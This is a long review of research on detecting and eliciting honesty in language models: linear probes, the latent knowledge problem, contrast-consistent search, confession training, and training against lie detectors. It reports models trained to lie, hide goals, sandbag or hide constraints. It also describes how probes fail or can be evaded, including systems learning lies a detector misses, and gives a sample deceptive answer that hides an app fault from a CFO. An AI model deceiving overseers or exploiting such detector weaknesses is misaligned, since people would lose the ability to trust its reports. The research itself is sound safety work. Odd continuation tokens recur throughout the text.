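Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model from Google, with rewards for telling allies the truth and lying to rivals, until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, a probe trained on allies had an AUROC for the truth of 0.006 on rivals, averaged over three training runs. The same probe had an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe that measured only the prescribed answer would produce these results whether or not the truth was still present in the activations, so they don't show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

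The confusion does not always happen. Two other models learned to give every rival the same value, whatever the secret was. Probes trained on allies still found the truth on rivals, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. These models lied to rivals about half the time, which could be mistaken for occasional deception. An evaluator can recognise the pattern by calculating the rate of lying separately for each secret value, because it is near 0% for one and 100% for the other.

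### Mixing honest and deceptive contexts

The remedy is to add conversations with rivals to the training data, labelled with the true value. A probe that follows the prescribed answer would then get those conversations wrong, so fitting favours weights that work for both groups. On the same Gemma model and test rounds, the mixed probe's AUROC was 1.000, up from 0.006, so a linear probe could still detect the truth. However, the mixed probe had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal numbers, so separating the labels may not explain the whole gain.

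A related mistake is to train a new probe for each condition and treat any change in its score as a change in the model. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fifteen instructions to deceive rivals and trained a probe on allies under one of them. On the other fourteen, that fixed probe had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000. New probes, each trained on allies under one instruction, ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. For one instruction, the fixed probe and the new one were both perfectly accurate on allies, but on rivals the fixed probe scored 0.986 and the new one scored 0.080. A low score from a new probe may therefore reflect chance in how the probe was fitted.

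Jayabahu points out most of the experiment's important limits. The prompt states the secret, so the probe may be detecting a copy of the prompt rather than anything the model has worked out. In a harder version, the model had to infer the value from a comparison, such as whether one queue was shorter than another. A mixed probe did no better than chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated value was readable by layer 4. This delay is evidence against simple copying. But a mixed probe trained on stated secrets fell to 0.282 on inferred ones, and three attempts failed to train a model to treat allies and rivals differently in the harder version. All the main results also come from one game with single-letter answers.

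The most serious practical limit of mixed training is that it needs deceptive contexts with known answers. An evaluator who has never caught the system lying can create such contexts by instructing or pressuring it to lie, but cannot be sure that these lies resemble the ones the probe needs to detect.

A detector trained directly on lies raises another problem. If the model always lies to rivals and never to allies, then "this answer is a lie" and "this user is a rival" are the same label. The usual training method has the same weakness, because it compares answers given under an honest instruction with answers given under a deceptive one. If a model lies at rate d_h under the honest instruction and d_d under the deceptive one, and each supplies half the examples, the label for the instruction matches the label for lying in a share

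½ × [(1 − d_h) + d_d]

of cases where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie. With one pair of instructions, Gemma-2-9B never lied under the first and always lied under the second, so the share was 1. With five differently worded pairs, the rates were 12% and 85%, and the share was 0.86. The remaining 14% of examples are the ones that can show whether a detector responds to the lie or to the instruction.

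Ying and colleagues avoid much of this problem in their data on sycophancy. In every example, a user claims expertise and states a preferred answer. In half of the examples, that answer contradicts the model's earlier one and the model gives in. In the other half, it matches the model's earlier answer, so the model is honest when it agrees. A probe therefore cannot separate the lies from the honest answers just by detecting a user who claims expertise and states a preference.

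### Moving a probe to another kind of truth

A probe could pass all these checks on questions about stories and still fail on questions about medicine. There was already some evidence that probes transfer well. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements also worked on question answering. Not every model had a consistent pattern for truth, and the pattern was stronger in more capable models.

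Ying and colleagues tested transfer more broadly. They collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. They placed the statements in the model's reply and trained a probe on each kind. They also trained and tested probes on sycophantic answers and on a set they call expectation-inverted. In that set, the model is prompted to pretend to be a dishonest person, and a *true* statement counts as the lie because it breaks the user's expectation.

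| Training data | Test data | AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Any one kind | The same kind | Above 0.95 |
| Definitions | Facts about the world | 0.99 |
| Sycophantic answers | Definitions | 0.60 |
| Any of the five kinds of statement | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted answers | About 0.55 |
| Expectation-inverted answers | The five kinds of statement | About 0.28 |

The last figure, an AUROC of 0.28, is probably due in part to the labels. If the probe had learned literal truth from labels that call true statements lies, it would rank ordinary statements backwards and have an AUROC near 0, and 0.28 suggests that this partly happened. Ren and colleagues would call a true statement honest even if the model was supposed to be pretending, so the result reflects what the labels mean more than how well probes catch lies. The failure on sycophancy is more worrying because the thesis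 writer's pressure is of exactly that kind.

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the kinds of deception together, it performed about as well on each kind as the best probe trained on a single kind. So one pattern covers every kind, though training on one kind often fails to find it. But the test answers were of the same kinds as the training answers, and the researchers warn that such a probe may still miss new kinds of deception.

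Al Zami and colleagues ran a harder test, using six sets of honest and dishonest answers from Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on one set had an average AUROC of 0.983 on that set and 0.732 on the other five, and 6 of the 30 transfers were worse than chance. Training on five sets and testing on the sixth raised the average from 0.732 to 0.850. Varied training data can therefore help a probe detect even a kind of lie that it was not trained on.

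Al Zami and colleagues also tried a method that needs no labelled lies. The model played deceptive and honest characters, and the difference between its average activations in the two kinds of role served as the probe. This probe reached an average AUROC of 0.916 across the six sets, but its lead over the probe trained on five sets disappeared when they left out the denials of hazardous knowledge (0.917 against 0.915). It failed on Qwen2.5-72B, one of the four models tested. Giving the characters more varied questions made it slightly worse, with an average AUROC of 0.881 for all the questions together and 0.911 for the best single group. Ying and colleagues found that combining kinds of data works well, but they added labelled examples rather than questions for a role-play, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

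The two studies agree better on why transfer fails. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and a probe transfers well if its direction resembles that of a probe trained on the new data. An ordinary comparison of two directions gives too much importance to activations that hardly vary, so Ying and colleagues weight it by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations:

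similarity = wₐᵀ Σ w_b / √(wₐᵀ Σ wₐ × w_bᵀ Σ w_b).

This measure explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the unweighted one. Al Zami and colleagues found a smaller advantage in their role-play data (67% against 41%). However, calculating the measure requires training a probe on labelled examples from the new data, and anyone who has those labels can measure the AUROC directly. The measure therefore helps explain a failure, but predicting one on unlabelled questions requires other methods.

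### Before and after post-training

Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with their base versions, which had not gone through post-training, the stage that includes training on ratings. Probes trained on ordinary statements detected sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions, even though nobody had trained these models against a probe.

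The researchers suggest that this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but the comparison cannot establish that because post-training also changes a great deal else. In two Qwen models, the gap appeared only with a much larger penalty on the probe's weights, so its size depends partly on how the evaluator fits the probe. The gap is still a good reason to retest a probe after any further training of the system.

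Probes may be even less accurate on models deliberately trained to deceive. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to conceal a behaviour, such as doing badly on purpose in mathematics, and checked that the models' written reasoning showed knowledge of it. Detectors that used activations or answer probabilities had balanced accuracies (the average of accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 81% to 85% when prompts told the original models to lie, but only 50% to 65% on the models trained to lie. Guessing would give 50%.

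### Layer, difficulty and wording

Whether a probe works can depend on the layer it is trained on. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, the probes were nearly perfect on the first type and had an AUROC near 0 on the second. They had apparently learned a feature that reverses when a sentence contains "not". Probes trained the same way on the middle layers handled both types.

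Jayabahu found a similar reversal at the other end of the model. Probes trained on allies that failed at the last layer had often worked perfectly in earlier layers, before the answer the model was about to give dominated the fit. Al Zami and colleagues saw the AUROC on denials of knowledge rise from 0.109 at layer 20 of Llama 3.3 70B to 0.936 at layer 40. These results favour the middle of the model, but the best layer varies with the task, so an evaluator should plot the results for every layer and choose one using data kept separate from the test.

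Harder questions can make a probe fail even on familiar subjects. Poulis and colleagues used the same cities in statements that required counting, for example that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on these statements had an AUROC of 0.82, while one trained on lists of two cities, where counting is unnecessary, had an AUROC of only 0.57. Probes for sums with two or three operations also did much worse than probes for sums with one.

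By contrast, Ying and colleagues' logic probes transferred well, but their logical statements were mostly short, such as "99 < 100". Both results could hold if probes transfer more easily between subjects than from simple questions to complicated ones. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer the harder questions. If a model cannot count the cities, it may have no belief for a probe to find. The question about the navigator also requires combining scenes that are far apart, so a probe trained on simple facts about stories may not work on it.

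The wording of the prompt also affects the probe. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the fitted probes' directions changed substantially, and probes trained on the plain format became unreliable on some tasks. But probes trained on arithmetic with the question included transferred better to facts about cities. An evaluator should therefore train the probe in the format it will be used in.

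The wording of the reply can be even more misleading. Of the 139 lies about hazardous knowledge that Al Zami and colleagues examined, 125 were denials of knowledge. Checking whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916, almost as high as the probe's 0.936. They then kept only replies that consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. On these replies, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.779. Directions chosen at random reached as high as 0.733, so 0.5 would have been much too low a baseline. The role-play method scored 0.721, no better than the best random directions, which suggests that on these lies it had mostly been detecting the words of a denial.

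Even a probe that finds the truth may not show what the model uses to produce its answer. Jayabahu pushed the Gemma model's activations along the mixed probe's direction, but this made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. Ying and colleagues found that pushing along the direction shared by all their kinds of truth slightly weakened a model's preference for correct answers, while pushing along directions specific to one kind usually strengthened it. A probe can therefore be useful for monitoring even if it can't be used to make the system honest.

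### A labelled set for the navigator's story

These results suggest which examples an evaluator should collect. Some questions should have "yes" as the correct answer and others "no", and each should come from a neutral user, a user who wants a yes and a user who wants a no. If the system knows every answer but always gives in to pressure, the labels are:

| User | Correct answer is yes | Correct answer is no |
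|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Yes" (honest) | "No" (honest) |
| Wants a yes | "Yes" (honest) | "Yes" (lie) |
| Wants a no | "No" (lie) | "No" (honest) |

In the last row, the system gives the same reply to the same kind of user, once as a lie and once honestly. A probe that separates those two cases cannot be relying on the words of the reply or the presence of pressure. The row above provides the same test for "yes". A real system will sometimes resist the pressure, and those replies can serve as further honest examples.

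The evaluator should report the AUROC for each of the last two rows as well as for the whole table. If all six cells contained the same number of answers, a probe that detected only whether the user was applying pressure would still have an overall AUROC of 0.75. Both kinds of lie occur under pressure, and so do two of the four kinds of honest answer, so the probe would score lies above half of the honest answers and the same as the other half. Within either of the last two rows, its AUROC would be 0.5.

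The evaluator should keep one kind of pressure, such as the thesis writer's, out of training and use it only in the final test. The evaluator can then compare the probe's result on that pressure with the results of many random directions on the same answers. If the probe does no better than the best random direction, the evaluator has no good reason to trust it on a new kind of pressure, however well it did on the other kinds.

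## Extending labelled truth to questions people cannot check

Every probe in the previous section learned from answers that people could mark true or false. People who have read the navigator's story can mark answers about it, but they cannot mark a system's answers about a million pages of shipping records, or about whether a long program contains a hidden flaw. People have the most to gain from an honest system on such questions, for which they have no labels.

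### The latent knowledge problem

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted images look good to people. Some actions would produce good-looking images by tampering with the cameras. The prediction model would have information about the tampering that a person who saw only the images would lack.

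Developers could try to draw out this knowledge by training the model to answer questions and rewarding correct answers. Three premises explain why that may fail:

1. People can label answers only where they can check them.
2. On those questions, "report what is true" and "report what a person would judge true" produce the same answers, so the labels fit both equally well.
3. On questions that people cannot check, the two can produce different answers.

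The labels therefore cannot show whether a system has learned to report what it represents or what a human judge would infer from limited evidence. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) calls the first kind of system a direct translator and the second a human simulator, using the 2021 report's names.

Suppose the people who label answers about the navigator have read only an abridged edition, which leaves out the scene with the fuel log. The abridged text is enough for them to label answers to most questions correctly. They know it doesn't settle whether the navigator knew, so they leave that question out. A direct translator and a human simulator would then earn identical rewards in training. If they were later asked whether the navigator knew, the direct translator would say yes, but the human simulator would say no, because a reader of the abridged edition would believe that she was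 shocked.

When developers reward approval, a system can learn from the judge's mistakes during training. Here the labels contain no mistakes and the problem remains.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the 2021 report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's. A system might represent the events of a story in terms that don't match any question a person would think to ask.

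### What correct feedback cannot guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned the argument into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They draw the system's environment as a diagram of variables, with arrows from causes to effects, and add nodes for the system's answer and its reward. A variable is latent for anyone who cannot observe it, and the reward may depend only on what the developers can observe. In their example, a weather model uses reports of temperature, rainfall and wind to answer questions. Nobody has measured the sunshine, so the reward cannot depend directly on whether an answer about sunshine is right.

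They call an answer y honest if the system considers no other answer more probable, given the information o that it has:

P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | o) for every other answer ŷ,

where the probabilities are the system's own.

Correct feedback encourages honesty on the questions it covers. If a system has enough information to settle a question and can use it, its best guess will be right, so the honest answer and the true answer are the same. Problems arise when the evaluator makes mistakes or when questions fall outside the training data.

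Friedl and colleagues call an evaluator's mistake learnable if the verdict the system would predict differs from the answer it considers most likely. They prove that if training includes learnable mistakes, every fully capable system copies the evaluator. For example, suppose readers of the abridged edition label 1,000 questions and get 50 wrong, all about characters whose words contradict an omitted scene. A system that copies the readers agrees with all 1,000 labels, while an honest system agrees with 950. If the 50 mistakes were random, no system could predict them, and copying the readers would score no higher than answering honestly.

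The main theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some on other questions. The proof compares two goals: giving the true answer and giving the answer the evaluator would accept. In training, the same behaviour is best for both goals, so a system that seeks the evaluator's acceptance performs perfectly. A training method that selects systems by performance alone may therefore produce it. On the other questions, this system repeats the evaluator's mistakes. Friedl and colleagues conclude that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct.

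The theorem rules out only certainty that training will produce an honest system. It gives no probability that training will go wrong, so it would hold even if 999 training runs in 1,000 produced an honest system. It also assumes that, for all the developers know, the training method might produce any of the equally capable systems. Much of the conclusion follows directly from that assumption. The proof also shows that a human simulator is always one of those systems if the evaluator would make mistakes anywhere outside training.

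The theorem would not apply to a training method with a reliable bias towards honest reporting. It is unclear whether ordinary training has this bias. Reporting an answer that the system already represents may be simpler than working out what a person would conclude. But language models learn from human writing, which trains them extensively to predict what people would say.

The claim about "behaviour alone" does not cover feedback based on a system's internal workings, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as future work. A probe trained on labels reads activations, but it offers no guarantee either. The evaluator fits the probe to labels, and labels that fit both "true" and "what a person would judge true" cannot separate the two, just as Jayabahu's conversations with allies could not separate the truth from the prescribed answer.

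A linear probe may still do better in practice, because it can find only what the system represents in a simple form. If the system represents the truth that way and does not represent a person's verdict at all, the probe cannot learn the verdict by mistake. However, a system that developers have trained against judges is more likely to represent their verdicts, since predicting them would have helped it earn reward.

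The theorem also assumes that people and the system describe the world with the same variables, so the mapping problem ARC describes is a further difficulty.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Easy-to-hard generalization means training on questions that people can check in the hope that the result holds on questions they cannot. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this with probes. They trained eight models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, separately on each of twelve sets of two-option questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each answers correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and makes a systematic error when it contains the name Bob. When Bob's name is in an addition problem, for example, the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

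The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The probes therefore faced harder questions than any in their training, in a setting where the model's own answers were unreliable. The measure of success was

share of the gap recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Probes trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts averaged 0.87, which set the ceiling. Probes trained on Bob's errors averaged 0.53, which set the floor. The best kind of probe reached 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. It recovered 89% when the questions did not also get harder.

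Results varied by subject, with the same kind of probe recovering 92% of the gap for review sentiment but only 40% for science questions. In later layers, probes sometimes followed the model's output instead of the correct answer. To avoid this, Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer where a probe came close to its best performance on familiar questions. More capable models gave better results, which is encouraging, but all these models are small and old by current standards.

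They also built a detector that flags unusual patterns in probe scores across all the layers. It learned what was normal from Alice's easy questions and needed no examples of false answers. Its average AUROC for separating Bob's hard questions from Alice's was about 0.94. The detector did worse on subjects where the model had barely learned Bob's errors, which suggests that it was picking up the errors themselves rather than the change of name.

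These experiments can distinguish the correct answer from the answer the model gives, but not from "what Alice would say", because Alice is right on the hard questions too. Human labellers are right on easy questions and often wrong on hard ones, and the experiments included no labeller like that.

An evaluator could fill that gap by training a probe on questions that readers of the abridged edition answer correctly, then testing it on questions that they get wrong and readers of the full story get right. The two groups disagree on every test question, so an AUROC well above 0.5 against the correct answers would be direct evidence that the probe had not learned to predict its labellers' answers.

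### Looking for truth without labels

Unsupervised elicitation uses no truth labels, so labelling mistakes cannot affect it. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, relies on exactly one of two contradictory statements being true. An evaluator gives the model a question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and records the activations each time. CCS then trains a probe on these activations so that its scores for the two versions sum to about one, as the probabilities of such statements should.

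If p₁ is the probe's score for "The navigator knew: yes" and p₂ is its score for "The navigator knew: no", training minimises

(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + [min(p₁, p₂)]²

over many such pairs. The consistency term, on the left, is smallest when the scores add up to 1. The confidence term, on the right, is smallest when one of them is 0, which stops the probe from scoring everything 0.5.

| Score for "yes" | Score for "no" | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
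|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows give opposite answers but have the same perfect loss, so the loss does not determine which end of the CCS scale means "true". Mallen and colleagues used labelled examples to determine this. This is a small exception to the rule against labels, and a few checkable questions should usually be enough.

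A more serious weakness is that properties other than truth can also hold for exactly one statement in each pair. For example, if the thesis writer has said that the navigator is innocent, he agrees with "no" and disagrees with "yes". A probe that detects his opinion can therefore reach zero loss without detecting anything about the story.

CCS was disappointing on the quirky models. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions alone, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, even though an unsupervised method needs no answers and so should be able to use the hard ones too. A related method fell from 54% to 36%. On one model, varying the wording of the prompts reduced CCS's recovery from 67% to about zero. Mallen and colleagues found, however, that these methods seldom followed the model's false output, which they consider the methods' main attraction.

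### Three conditions that mislead these methods

Much of the earlier evidence came from convenient data, with balanced numbers of true and false statements, no strong distractions and a definite answer to every question. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed each of these conveniences in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, before any post-training, and compared several ways of scoring a statement as true or false:

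- asking the model directly;
- bootstrapped prompting, in which the model labels some examples and then sees its own labels in the prompt when it labels more;
- unsupervised probes, including CCS and a probe based on the main direction in which contradictory pairs differ;
- an easy-to-hard probe, trained on labelled comparisons of numbers;
- mixtures of easy-to-hard and unsupervised methods.

| Condition | Test | Result |
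|---|---|---|
| Distracting feature | A professor endorses one of two solutions to a maths problem | Most methods lose more than 10 points of accuracy |
| Distracting feature | One solution has odd punctuation | Most methods stay within 5 points |
| Distracting feature | One solution is in the past or future tense | Most methods stay within 2 points |
| Unbalanced data | 99% or 100% of the training examples are safe computer commands | No method exceeds an AUROC of 0.75 except the easy-to-hard probe, which reaches 0.87 on the larger model and 0.67 on the smaller |
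| Unanswerable questions | Maths solutions mixed with political opinions | Every method is about as confident about politics as about maths, or more so |

The professor's endorsement was the distracting feature that did the most damage. It went to a solution chosen at random, so it carried no information about which was right. It resembles the pressure from the thesis writer. Canavan and colleagues suggest that a feature misleads these methods more when it is more prominent in what the model represents.

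The same pattern appeared in features that occur naturally. One dataset consists of political statements, each with a label for factual correctness and an unrelated label for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, every method except one type of mixture sorted the statements more by political leaning than by correctness. In another dataset, of comments on news sites, the prompt asked which comments were sexually explicit. Every method except bootstrapped prompting tracked toxicity at least about as closely as it tracked sexual explicitness. Clear instructions were therefore not enough to make these methods track the intended feature.

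Evaluators who look for rare lies will mostly have honest answers to train on, and without labels they cannot tell how unbalanced their data are. CCS is vulnerable to this imbalance because of how it prepares the activations. The evaluator subtracts the average activation of all the "yes" versions from each of them, and does the same for "no", to stop the probe from simply detecting the word "yes". If every claim in the training set is true, the "yes" version is always the true one, so the subtraction also removes the difference between true and false.

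On maths problems, CCS did get much worse when every solution in the training set was correct. When every solution was wrong, it did at least as well as with balanced data, although the same reasoning predicts failure there too. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it. An evaluator who knew a dataset was unbalanced would still struggle to predict how that would affect CCS.

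The computer commands are closer to real use. Each example is a sequence of ten commands from a model, which was either doing its assigned task or secretly downloading and running a harmless stand-in for malware. Results were already low with balanced data. A companion post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), attributes this partly to distractions such as answer length.

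The easy-to-hard probe did best because it never trained on the unbalanced set. But its score of 0.87 may be too high, because a probe could have gained some of its accuracy by recognising a weaker model's style. That model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones.

**Unanswerable questions.** A person might ask whether the navigator was right to keep quiet, which has no agreed answer. A good method would give such questions scores in the middle of its scale and keep extreme scores for questions it can settle. To measure this, Canavan and colleagues calculated how much of the total variation in scores came from the maths problems:

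relative confidence = ½Var(M) / [½Var(M) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_M − μ_P)²],

where M and P are the scores for maths and politics, and μ_M and μ_P are their averages. If the two sets of scores have the same average and the same spread, the result is 50%. If the averages are equal but the maths scores have nine times the variance, it is 90%.

Some methods ranked maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but none had a relative confidence of 60% or more. Bootstrapped prompting came to mark every politically liberal answer as correct, a failure that could happen wherever a model's training has given it a consistent opinion. Some unsupervised methods had learned to tell maths from politics, which Canavan and colleagues acknowledge is partly due to the artificial mixture of subjects.

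### Mixing easy labels with unsupervised training

Canavan and colleagues trained one probe on a weighted sum of two losses, the ordinary loss on labelled number comparisons and the CCS loss on unlabelled hard questions. They wanted the easy labels to keep the probe from learning a feature other than truth, which can happen in unsupervised training, and the CCS loss to train it on the hard questions that the labels don't cover.

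They also combined up to 256 different probes, in the hope that at least some would have found the truth. In one version, a probe's influence depended on its AUROC on the easy labels:

weight ∝ e^((AUROC − 0.5) / 0.1).

A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy questions gets about twenty times the weight of one with 0.6. Another version used no labels and reversed any probe that disagreed with the rest on more than half the examples.

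No mixture performed well under all three conditions. Combined probes based on the main directions of difference were the only method that resisted political leaning, but they failed on the news comments. Agreement among probes is weak evidence when a distraction is strong, because most of them may be detecting the distraction.

The study probably underestimates how well easy-to-hard training works because it trained on a single set of number comparisons, although adding other simple statements made little difference in early tests. It also left out methods that retrain the whole model, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. Newer models might do better. People want unsupervised elicitation for tasks where they have no labels, such as detecting an AI that breaks the law in ways humans would not notice. Even with these limits to the study, Canavan and colleagues warn that if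 the method fails on such tasks, no one will find out until the failure causes serious harm, even if the method did well on ordinary benchmarks. They recommend testing new methods on data that contain the expected difficulties and for which the evaluators secretly have the answers.

### Honesty training on unrelated examples

Wang and colleagues at Anthropic compared a wider range of methods under a similar restriction. The methods could use labelled data from unrelated tasks but no labels, demonstrations or other guidance that required an understanding of the test itself. They tested five kinds of lying, all in Claude models:

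| Test | What the model lies about | Why it lies |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | Facts it knows or has in its context | The prompt puts it under pressure |
| Harm pressure | Answers to multiple-choice questions | The user seems to intend harm |
| Password lock | Solutions to maths problems | Training taught it to do badly without a password |
| Secret constraint | An instruction written in a simple cipher | Training taught it to obey the instruction and deny knowing it |
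| Hidden goal | Its aim of exploiting biases in the reward model | Training taught it to conceal the aim |

Training the models on confessions improved their honesty the most. The researchers had a model generate about 10,000 system prompts that encourage deception, such as one telling a car adviser to play down brake faults. They wrote no examples about the five tests. In the training examples, the adviser admitted what its instructions were or that its earlier advice had been false. Averaged over the five tests, honesty rose from 27% to 52%, and to 65% when a prompt also asked for complete honesty. Further training on code, web text or ordinary instructions had a clearly smaller effect, so the improvement did not come simply from disturbing the models' habit of lying.

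The combined method reached or nearly reached 80% honesty on MASK, harm pressure and the secret constraint. It did worst on the hidden goal, where a model may only partly represent its own aims.

Detecting lies was harder to improve. Showing a model its own transcript in a new conversation and asking whether it contained false statements gave an average AUROC of 0.82. Using the model trained on confessions as the judge raised this to 0.88. The models had learned to lie but not to defend their lies when questioned in a new conversation, so the simpler method may work much less well on a system that lies consistently.

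Probes did poorly when Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the result of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, whose probe had an AUROC of 0.964 on role-played lies by Llama 3.3 70B. With a similar set-up on Claude Haiku 3.5, Wang and colleagues got 0.696, and the best of many variations reached 0.816. Results on the hidden goal were also poor, and they then stopped work on probes. They warn that methods they abandoned early might have done better with more effort.

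The secret constraint is most relevant to the latent knowledge problem. A human simulator modelled on someone who cannot read the cipher would keep denying the instruction, but the trained model usually revealed it. This is evidence that honesty learned from checkable examples can extend to information an overseer lacks. However, the cipher only shifts each letter by a fixed number of places, and a person could break it in minutes. The researchers also needed the correct answers to measure success and identify the best method, and those answers would not be available for questions nobody can check.

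### Using evidence to make more questions checkable

Another approach is to reduce the number of questions that nobody can check. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers first worked out from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846, Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope, about one degree from the predicted position. His observation made a latent fact observable, so earlier claims about it could be marked right or wrong.

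Evidence can do the same for readers of the abridged edition. Suppose an evaluator shows them the missing log scene, but not a later scene which reveals that the captain had known about the fuel as well:

| Question | Truth | Reader of the abridged edition | Same reader with the log scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the ship leave on time? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did the navigator know about the fuel? | Yes | No | Yes |
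| Did the captain know? | Yes | No | No |

The question about the navigator can distinguish a direct translator from a simulator of the abridged reader, but no number of questions like the one about the ship's departure can. New labels on questions like the navigator one are therefore far more useful than the same number of labels on easy questions. A system could still learn to predict what a reader *with* the log scene would say, and the question about the captain would expose that only if somebody could check the answer. More evidence lets people check more questions, but not all of them, and Friedl and colleagues doubt that every fact of interest will ever be observable.

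The quality of the new labels matters as much as their number. Human judges in Khan and colleagues' debates were right 88% of the time. If an evaluator had 1,000 correct labels and used such debates to add 1,000 more, about 120 of the new ones would be wrong, and an honest system would agree with about 1,880 of the 2,000. If the judges' mistakes followed a pattern, such as trusting whichever side quoted more, a system that had learned the pattern could agree with all 2,000. The enlarged set would then reward a human simulator, which the original labels only failed to rule out.

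Keeping only verdicts given with at least 75% confidence helps, but at the rates in those debates, about 39 of 650 labels would still be wrong. An evaluator should therefore prefer evidence that settles a question, such as a measurement, a program that runs or a passage that a reader can look up in context, over evidence that merely persuades. Where only arguments are available, a specialist should check a random sample of the verdicts for patterns in the mistakes.

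*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes a way to use labels of unequal quality. During training, developers tell the model how reliable the oversight behind each label is. When they use the model, they ask it to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. This could work if the model learns what separates good evaluators from poor ones. But none of the labels came from an ideal evaluator, so the model has to extrapolate, and several extrapolations will fit the evaluators it has seen.

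An evaluator who has made some questions newly checkable should also keep part of them out of training. Suppose 40 such questions remain, all of which the abridged readers would get wrong, and the trained system answers all 40 correctly. If they are a random sample of such questions, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the system follows the abridged readers' verdict on fewer than

1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 7%

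of them. The figure applies to questions like the one about the navigator. It does not cover questions like the one about the captain, where even the better-informed readers would be wrong.

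## Training a system against a probe

A probe takes little compute to run, so developers could use one to choose which answers a person should check carefully before those answers become training data. But a lie the probe misses may earn more reward than the truth, so a system could learn to lie in ways the probe doesn't detect, just as systems trained on human approval can learn to persuade a judge.

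### How the detector enters the training

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested whether this happens. Its procedure, SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors), uses two kinds of labeller. Trusted labellers can recognise lies but are expensive, while cheap labellers tend to prefer a lie unless warned about it. In a talk about the work, *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, Cundy (2025) says that checking one transcript of an AI system programming for signs of deception could cost thousands of dollars.

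For the experiment, Cundy and Gleave had language models write DolusChat, a set of 65,000 simulated conversations. Each contains some background facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one conversation, the background facts include a log of a fault that made an app recommend unsuitable material to children. The company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. The truthful answer describes the fault, and the deceptive one says that nothing unusual has happened and that use of the app is up by 12%. An answer counts as deceptive if the background facts directly contradict it, so the model always has the truth in its context.

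The experiment had five steps:

1. Cundy and Gleave trained a linear probe on 5% of the conversations, using the true labels. It read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, at the middle layer and the last token of each answer.
2. They ran the probe on the answers in another 90% of the conversations and flagged those that scored above a threshold.
3. A simulated trusted labeller handled the flagged answers and a simulated cheap labeller handled the rest. For each pair, their preferences determined which answer was marked "chosen" and which "rejected".
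4. They trained the Llama model on these labels.
5. They asked the trained model questions from the last 5% of the conversations, and GPT-4o judged whether its answers were deceptive. GPT-4o agreed with human labels on 91 of 100 answers.

The probe played no part in training after the third step. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers have used a probe's score directly as a training target and found that models can learn to lower the score without behaving any better. That paper, which is separate from *Telling FIBS*, repeats the SOLiD experiment with much larger models. In both SOLiD studies, the system can learn about the probe only through the labels.

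### What a lie earns

Cundy and Gleave gave an undetected lie a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. The labels are partly random, and the chance that the lie in a pair is marked "chosen" is

e^(reward for the lie) / [e^(reward for the lie) + e^(reward for the truth)].

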